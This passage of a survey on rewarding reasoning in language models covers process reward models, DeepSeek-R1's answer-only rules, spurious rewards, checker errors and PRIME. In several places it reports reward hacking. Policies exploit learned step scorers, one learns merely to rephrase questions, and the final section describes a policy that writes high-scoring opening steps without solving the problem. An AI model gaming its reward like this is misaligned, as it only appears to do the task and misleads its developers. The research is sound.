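Lightman and colleagues list three changes from the earlier work that may explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers: a more capable base model, about 80 times as many human step labels, and harder problems. No experiment varied these one at a time, but the difficulty of the problems probably matters a good deal. Marking a whole solution wrong nearly locates the mistake when there are only three short steps, but in a longer solution the mistake could be in many more places. Later results with automatic labels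 fit this explanation, since the PRM's lead over the ORM was again larger on MATH than on GSM8K.

The two studies also left open the main question about training, which is whether rewarding each step works better than rewarding only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the generator with reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues did, and final-answer error was nearly the same after training against the ORM (12.7%) and the PRM (12.9%).

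### Step labels from sampled completions

Most research groups cannot annotate 75,000 solutions by hand, and the task becomes harder as the mathematics does. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated the annotation. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, a language model called the completer receives the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. A program then counts how many completions reach the known answer.

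Suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed. The soft label for the step is 6/8, or 0.75. The hard label is 1, because at least one completion succeeded. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) instead trained on soft labels.

Neither label measures whether the step itself is correct. For example, a solution that sums the primes below 20, which total 77, lists all eight correctly but then writes 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 18 instead of 17. Of eight completions from that step, six re-add the full list and get 77, while two continue from 18 and get 78. The wrong step receives a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1, the same as a correct step with six successful completions out of eight. A completer that is better at recovering from mistakes is therefore more likely to give wrong steps high labels.

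The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is correct but the completer can finish the problem only 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight completions fail and the step is labelled bad. More completions reduce this risk but increase the risk of labelling a wrong step good. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen.

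Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared the automatic labels with human ones on 160 steps from GSM8K. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions per step and became less accurate with more, which the researchers attributed to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew. Yet PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The sample was also small and limited to school arithmetic, while the method is meant for harder problems.

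Despite these faults, the labels were useful. When the PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, it got 44.5% of 500 MATH problems right, against 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, it beat the ORM by only 1.4 points. Training on the automatically labelled data also produced a better PRM for MATH than training on the human-labelled PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the open models being scored.

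In reinforcement learning, the PRM gave the policy a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM gave one reward at the end. But the PRM was then too weak to help select the improved policy's solutions. Using it to choose among them got 41.1% of the 500 MATH problems right, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Before training, the PRM had been ahead by 2.2 points.

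Sampling completions for every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, a method that needs fewer completions. A PRM needs labels only up to the first mistake, so OmegaPRM uses binary search to find it. Given a 16-step solution with a wrong answer, the method samples completions from the end of step 8. If any reach the correct answer, it looks for the mistake in steps 9 to 16, and if none do, in steps 1 to 8. Halving the range each time takes four rounds instead of 16, so with eight completions per round, the method samples 32 completions instead of 128.

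OmegaPRM also stores the completions in a tree, where each branch continues differently from a shared beginning. When selecting the next completion to examine, it favours those that went wrong from a point where most others succeeded. These are likely to contain an avoidable mistake, much like the convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues sent to their annotators.

The method produced 1.5 million step labels without human annotation. When the resulting PRM weighted the votes, Gemini Pro's success rate on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, although voting itself accounts for part of that gain. The search has the same weakness as the labels, because it assumes that a successful completion proves the earlier steps correct. It therefore finds the point after which the completer can no longer reach the correct answer, which is not necessarily the first mistake. In the primes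 example, it would skip the false sum and look for the mistake in a later step.

### Rewarding progress

If a label measures the chance of success, perhaps the reward should be the amount by which a step changes that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, made this argument after noting that automatically labelled PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2%, especially in reinforcement learning. Write Q for the chance of reaching the right answer after a step and V for the chance before it. The progress made by the step is then

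A = Q − V

In the primes example, suppose that seven of eight completions succeed from the correct list and six of eight succeed after the false sum. The false sum scores 0.75 by the first method, but its progress is 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125. The negative sign correctly marks the false sum as a step backward, although a difference of one success between two sets of eight completions could easily be due to chance.

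The distinction also matters in beam search, where a policy writes several possible next steps, a scorer keeps the most promising partial solutions, and the process repeats. If the scorer uses only Q, a poor step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 ranks above a good one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. Keeping the poor step fills the beam with variations on one idea. Setlur and colleagues therefore score a step by Q + αA, where A measures progress and α sets its weight.

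Setlur and colleagues measure a step's progress, A, as the change it makes to the chance that a separate model, the prover, will solve the problem. Using the policy's own chance of success would add nothing in reinforcement learning, because an outcome reward, averaged over many attempts, already credits each step with the change it makes to that chance. A very weak or very strong prover gives almost every step zero progress, because it fails or succeeds regardless of the step. When the researchers rewarded a policy with a strong prover's Q values, which measure the prover's chance of success after each step, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. This useless step scored highly because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

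A convenient prover is the policy itself with several tries. If it succeeds from some point with probability q, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Compare two steps, one leaving the policy with a 10% chance and the other with 30%:

| Tries (K) | After the first step | After the second step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
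| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Of the three options, allowing four tries separates the steps most clearly, and it was also the best choice in most of the search experiments. A prover can even be weaker than the policy. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

On MATH, with Google's Gemma 2 models, beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, the gain over an ORM was more than 6%, and training was five to six times as sample-efficient. The trained policy also solved problems that the original policy had failed to solve in 256 attempts. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed solution, including useful steps that a progress reward would reinforce.

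However, this approach gives up the focus on correct steps that Lightman and colleagues valued. Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should not mainly measure mathematical correctness, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. This makes sense if only the answer matters, but in a proof or an explanation for a student, a wrong step is a failure even if it helps the model finish.

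### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that step scores don't require step labels at all. They trained an ORM on right and wrong answers, but gave its reward the form of the implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization:

r(y) = β ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π is the model being trained as a reward model and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the reward divides naturally among the tokens. The running total up to step t is

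qₜ = β ln[ π(y₁…yₜ) / π_ref(y₁…yₜ) ]

and the reward for step t is qₜ − qₜ₋₁, the amount that the step adds.

Any sum can be divided up, so the question is whether the parts mean anything. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total is a kind of average of the final rewards that the reference model would reach from that point:

qₜ = β ln E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

The proof uses the definition of r, which makes exp(r(y)/β) equal to π(y)/π_ref(y). This is the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the continuation. Averaging over the reference model's continuations multiplies each continuation's ratio by its probability under π_ref, which cancels the denominator and leaves its probability under π. These probabilities add up to 1, so the average equals the ratio for the text so far, and β times its logarithm is qₜ.

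This average lies between the two labels in Math-Shepherd. It approaches the ordinary mean, as in the soft label, when β is very large, and the maximum, as in the hard label, when β is near zero. If six of eight equally likely continuations had a reward of 1 and two had 0, the average would be 0.83 with β = 1 and 0.99 with β = 0.05, the value used in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues consider an intermediate value an advantage because hard labels overestimate a step's prospects, and soft labels underestimate them when the completer is weak.

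Implicit PRMs save a lot of computation. Math-Shepherd's method needs 80 extra solutions to label a ten-step solution with eight completions per step, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting such data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM. They trained their implicit PRM on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. It beat their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd at choosing among solutions on MATH, and training it further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

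The theorem applies only to the rewards the model has learned, though, which may be wrong. If the ORM wrongly favours some kind of solution, its step scores will consistently predict that wrong reward. The false positive problem also remains, because every label still comes from the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes several later methods that also do without step labels, some relying on outcomes and others on a model's evaluation of its own steps.

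### Can these models find the mistake?

Most of these experiments evaluated a PRM by whether it picked solutions with the right final answer. This is a fair test of usefulness, but it doesn't directly test whether the PRM can find wrong steps, which is its purpose. A PRM could score well by recognising likely answers without checking the reasoning.

*ProcessBench*, published by Zheng and colleagues in December 2024, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that every step is correct. Human experts labelled its 3,400 solutions, which cover problems ranging from GSM8K to mathematical olympiads. A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a model that calls every solution correct scores zero.

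The PRM released with Math-Shepherd had an average F1 of 31.5 on the benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached 56.5, which suggests that human labels were worth their cost for this purpose. General language models not trained as PRMs did better still when prompted to criticise each step. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that existing PRMs generally failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a step verifier for laboratory protocols, cites the benchmark as a reason to compare trained verifiers with prompted critics.

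In January 2025 much the same team explained part of the failure in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions were worse at locating errors than PRMs trained on human labels or on a language model's judgements of each step. The sampling method had used the completer's ability to finish a problem as a proxy for the correctness of the step, as in the primes example.

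They also found that best-of-n tests, which credit a PRM when the solution it picks has the right answer, had made earlier PRMs look better than they were. They checked right-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model and found a wrong step in about 5% of those on GSM8K and about 43% of those on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Best-of-n penalizes a PRM for rejecting such solutions and rewards it for missing the error. Several PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in a large share of solutions, a sign that they had drifted towards judging the answer.

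Sampled completions alone had not produced good step labels, so they kept a training example only when the completions and a language model judge agreed on where the first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the rest had an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, which showed that the filter could produce good labels.

Better error detection doesn't make a PRM safe to train against. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is still a learned judge, so a policy can game it at each step in ways that an automatic answer check prevents. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using PRM scores as the main reward, because a policy can exploit their systematic errors without reasoning any better. DeepSeek gave similar reasons for leaving PRMs out of R1's training, and the much longer chains of thought that followed made it harder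 to define a step.

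## 2025–2026: DeepSeek-R1 and rewards that check only the final answer

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when much of the research on rewards for reasoning concerned individual steps. DeepSeek trained the first model in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a reward based entirely on two fixed rules, using no step scores or learned reward. The model roughly matched an early version of OpenAI's o1 in competition mathematics.

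### Two rules and no reward model

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained on text. It prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. An accuracy rule compared the final answer with the known correct answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. A format rule checked that the reasoning was between its markers. Neither rule checked the content of the reasoning.

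The rules worked partly because DeepSeek chose problems that suited them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes with unit tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

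On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (71.0% in the first version of the paper). On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule rewarded length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000. Rewarding right answers was enough to make longer reasoning and self-correction more common, because both led to more right answers.

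### What DeepSeek tried and limited

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs) and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but their benefit in large-scale training was small relative to the computation they required. DeepSeek gives no measurements from these trials and cautions that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

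A second failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore moves in Go. The model broke an answer into parts, and a value model, which predicts how promising a partial answer is, guided the search. Text has far more possible continuations than Go has moves, so DeepSeek limited how far each branch could expand, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model accurate enough for the policy to keep improving.

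R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek built R1 by first training the base model on thousands of readable examples, then running reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards and an added reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this language reward slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek next retrained the base model on about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 reasoning solutions that it had selected for correctness. It then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

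That second stage brought back learned rewards for tasks such as writing, where no rule could check the response. The reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 generated the preferences, prompted to answer each question itself before comparing the two responses. A second reward model, for safety, was trained using 106,000 prompts.

To avoid the overoptimisation that Gao's group had measured in 2022, DeepSeek applied these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. When the rewards were used for longer, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 62.1% to 87.6%, but its AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model, so part of the AlpacaEval gain may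 reflect similarities between the answers that the judge and the reward model score highly.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate rules explain gains like R1's by replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model trained was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

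| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the benefit of correct rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models generally gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some became worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the training data of every model tested, spurious rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

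Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something Qwen already did before this training. In 65% of its solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output, because it could not run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any of this training.

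A random reward is unrelated to the response, so its average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues argued that random rewards can still strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping rule. If the rule stops a reward from raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one update, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Further rewards then have no effect on it, but penalties still do. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. On average, noise therefore favours tokens that were already likely. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, though individual runs still drifted up or down.

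Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suggested a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen did not reproduce the missing text of any problem. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

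Some of the gain also came from a low starting score. Qwen's base models scored much higher without the chat template, the formatting used for dialogue, and much of the apparent improvement only brought them back to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt.

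Contamination doesn't explain everything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models too. They calculated that the clipping bias was too small to be a useful signal, and that clipping mainly made the policy more confident. They argue that a stronger model gains more easily because it writes fewer wrong responses that random rewards can reinforce.

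*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this account with two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly after it began training on more specialised data. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, so luck in the rewards could not explain any difference between them. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version's score on synthetic problems rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs. The earlier version never finished above 9.5%.

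The average gains in that experiment were only 4.5 and 0.6 points. Random rewards therefore made the later model's results vary widely, with a few runs ending very well. This is more consistent with the unstable training Wu and colleagues reported than the best runs alone suggest. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

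The cause is still disputed, but a large gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward is good. This problem affects much of the literature. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in RLVR rewards, and 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The evidence for R1-Zero is stronger. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, though it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad held after its base model's data cutoff.

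### New ability, or the same ability more often?

If a random reward improves a model, it must be drawing on something the model could already do. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this is also largely true of correct rewards. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much better at one but stops it from ever solving the other:

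| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is 15 times as likely to be right on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models across several families, sizes and algorithms. They concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

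A plausible mechanism is that GRPO learns nothing from a group with no correct response. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no training signal.

However, pass@k overstates the base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A fair comparison at large k has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

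Other experiments found that training produced new abilities. In Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic test, training with correct rewards took Qwen past the limit they had estimated by sampling the base model repeatedly, although 16 attempts are few for estimating a limit. Setlur's group had reported that a policy trained with progress rewards solved problems that the original policy failed in 256 attempts. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) tested longer training by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks. It reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

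By 2026 the debate was mostly about the conditions under which RLVR can extend a model's abilities. The curriculum paper accepts that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's range, but argues that a planned order of problems can extend it. If the policy solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 0.016% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 15%, and ordinary training can then improve the policy on the harder problem. On this view, both sides could be right about their own experiments, because a short run on a fixed set of problems offers little opportunity for such a transition.

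The base model largely determines how much this training can achieve. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and its paper credits the "substantial potential" of pretrained models. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo versions that each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the two models' best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, so their starting scores did not predict which would improve more.

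A rise in success rate from 2% to 60% is valuable to a user who asks once, whether or not the ability is new. Whether it is new matters more for forecasting, because if rewards only make existing solutions more likely, further progress has to come from better base models or from ways of finding a first correct solution.

### When the checker is wrong

A rule can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). False negatives are common because the same answer can be written in many ways. A program that compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

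Checkers of different kinds make different mistakes:

| Checker and test | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially corrupted answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

Rule-based checkers miss more correct answers outside mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rules recognised 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. The paper also found that rules reject more correct answers as the model being trained becomes stronger. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The rule had most often rejected these because they differed from the reference answer in language, formatting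 or notation.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had rejected some correct ones.

The effect of such errors depends on how often the policy is right. Take 1,000 responses, of which 20% are correct, and a checker that rejects 15% of correct responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones:

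- Of the 200 correct responses, 170 receive the reward.
- Of the 800 wrong responses, 40 receive it too.

The checker rewards 210 responses, of which 40 (19%) are wrong. On harder problems, where only 2% of responses are correct, it would reward 17 correct and 49 wrong responses, so 74% of the rewarded responses would be wrong. When all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, an exact checker leaves the policy unchanged, but this checker accepts at least one of them 56% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, that wrong response gets an advantage of +3.87.

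Even so, a policy can learn from this checker. A correct response earns the reward 85% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so on average the reward still favours correct responses. Gupta and Joshi express the strength of this preference as

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

which is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80 here. If the errors are random, theory predicts that training goes in the right direction at a rate proportional to J, as long as J is above zero. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below zero it teaches the wrong answers. (The formula is exact when advantages are only centred on the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.)

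Experiments broadly agree. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. It learned nothing when they reversed half the questions' rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, and the Qwen result may be partly due to the strong prior knowledge that made random rewards effective. False positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same J. In a programming experiment with J = 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

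Errors are rarely random in practice. A rule that can't parse fractions, for example, fails on the same questions every time. Wrong reference answers that matched the policy's own typical mistakes lowered scores by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many there were. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do the most damage, and can make training collapse even if they are rare at first.

Correcting a checker's errors gives smaller gains than its error rate might suggest. *TinyV* uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The xVerify checker was much more accurate than a standard rule in standalone tests, but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. A policy trained with a stricter rule can often learn to write answers in the form the rule accepts, so some false negatives matter less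 over time.

### Beyond numbers and unit tests

The simplest way to extend rule-based rewards to other subjects is to keep the reference answer and replace the rule with a language model that judges whether the response agrees with that answer. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 this way to select some of R1's supervised examples. The company considers the method robust against reward hacking when answers are a phrase or a sentence, but less suitable for long writing, where correctness is more subjective.

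The 33.6% false positive rate in the table shows that relying on such a model is risky even for mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules where they work well and adding a model where they miss too many correct answers. It also found that models that output only a verdict were harder to fool than models that write out a judgement.

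Formal proof checkers make it possible to reward proofs, which DeepSeek left out. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks every inference. The check is exact, but it applies only to the formal statement. A person or a model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a bad translation can be trivially true. For example, a theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and others that were impossible to prove. In one system that translated ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct, and the weak point was the translation.

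A reference answer can also provide a reward without any checker. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer:

r = π(y* | x, z)

where x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought and y* is the reference answer. If the reasoning about the primes below 20 leaves the policy with a 30% chance of writing 77, the reward is 0.3. An exact match would give 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so the average is the same, but the probability gives a graded signal from a single attempt. VeriFree, a method from 2025, relies on this equivalence, which holds only when there is one correct way to write the answer.

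Longer answers break that condition. The probability of a ten-token answer is 0.35 if each token has a probability of 0.9, but it falls to 0.004 if one token has a probability of 0.01, which a reasonable synonym is enough to cause. Another method, RLPR, uses the average token probability instead, which falls only from 0.90 to 0.81. On general questions, RLPR's score ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model-based checker. But the average also falls only slightly when the unlikely token is decisive, such as a digit or the word "not". Gupta and Joshi report that rewards of this kind are still too low for correct paraphrases.

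Label-free methods also do without the reference answer. Majority voting uses the policy's most common answer to a question as the label. Researchers who tried this found that only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers usually vary, so even when the label is wrong, most of them don't match it and correctly receive a reward of 0.

That 92% doesn't guarantee that training reinforces correct answers. Suppose that 16 attempts at the primes problem give 78 three times, the correct answer, 77, twice, and 11 other answers once each. The most common answer, 78, becomes the label. The 11 other answers correctly receive 0, so 69% of the rewards are right. But the three responses that receive a reward are all wrong, each with an advantage of +2.08, and training discourages the two correct ones. This makes the next vote more likely to produce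 78.

Majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, but Shao and colleagues warned about this kind of result. When they tried the same method on other model families, it often gave no gain. In longer runs on larger datasets, every reward based only on the policy's own outputs eventually collapsed. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. An average score can hide the early damage. Across three models, training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and added it for only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved.

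A little outside checking prevents much of this. When researchers required a Lean proof before accepting the majority answer, one model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached with true labels. In another experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

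## 2025–2026: scoring the steps of long chains of thought and agent runs

A check of the final answer gives at most one bit of information, right or wrong, however long the response is. Responses to GSM8K problems run to a few hundred tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, collects these figures and explains that under GRPO, one wrong tool call on turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

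Averaging over many responses still moves the policy in the right direction, but slowly. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. Training needs about 800 responses with the step and 800 without it before that difference reaches twice its standard error. Many steps have an even smaller effect. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured the chance of success before and after each step of solutions to MATH problems and found that most steps barely changed it.

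The process reward models (PRMs) of 2021–2024 were built for short solutions with clear steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, as DeepSeek did, that steps are hard to define in longer reasoning. They also point out that a wrong step can help by ruling out a path. For example, a model adding up the primes below 20 might wrongly include 1 and get 78, then correct the mistake and finish with 77. Uesato's annotators marked everything after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a scorer trained on their labels would penalise the correction too.

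### PRIME: updating the scorer during training

A third difficulty is that the policy keeps changing while the scorer stays the same. Cui and colleagues designed PRIME to update the scorer as well, without any step labels. It uses the implicit PRM of Yuan and colleagues, which learns only from right and wrong answers but gives every token a reward. The scorer and its fixed reference model can both start as copies of the policy, so at first every token's reward is zero. Each round of training then goes as follows:

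1. The policy writes four responses to each problem, and a rule marks them right or wrong.
2. PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scorer gives each remaining token a reward, then trains on the new right and wrong marks.
4. Each token's advantage combines two parts: how the response's mark compares with those of the other three, and the total of the token rewards from that point on, less a baseline.

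Cui and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model that had already had some supervised training, using competition mathematics and programming problems. After 240 steps, the model averaged 41.0% over seven benchmarks, against 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. PRIME matched the other run's final training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

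Updating the scorer mattered more than giving it a good start. The researchers also tried a PRM trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples. When they froze it, its accuracy began high and then fell as the policy's responses changed. Even with updates, it did worse than a scorer that began as a copy of the policy. PRIME still needs an answer check on every response, so it can't be used on tasks that lack one, and any errors in the check carry over into the token rewards.

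### How policies exploit step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it as the only reward, with no check of the final answer. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by adding up all the rewards from that step onward. With this sum, training collapsed by training step 25. The policy had learned to write opening steps about how to approach the problem, which the PRM scored highly, without going on to solve it. By training step 80, its average score had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%.

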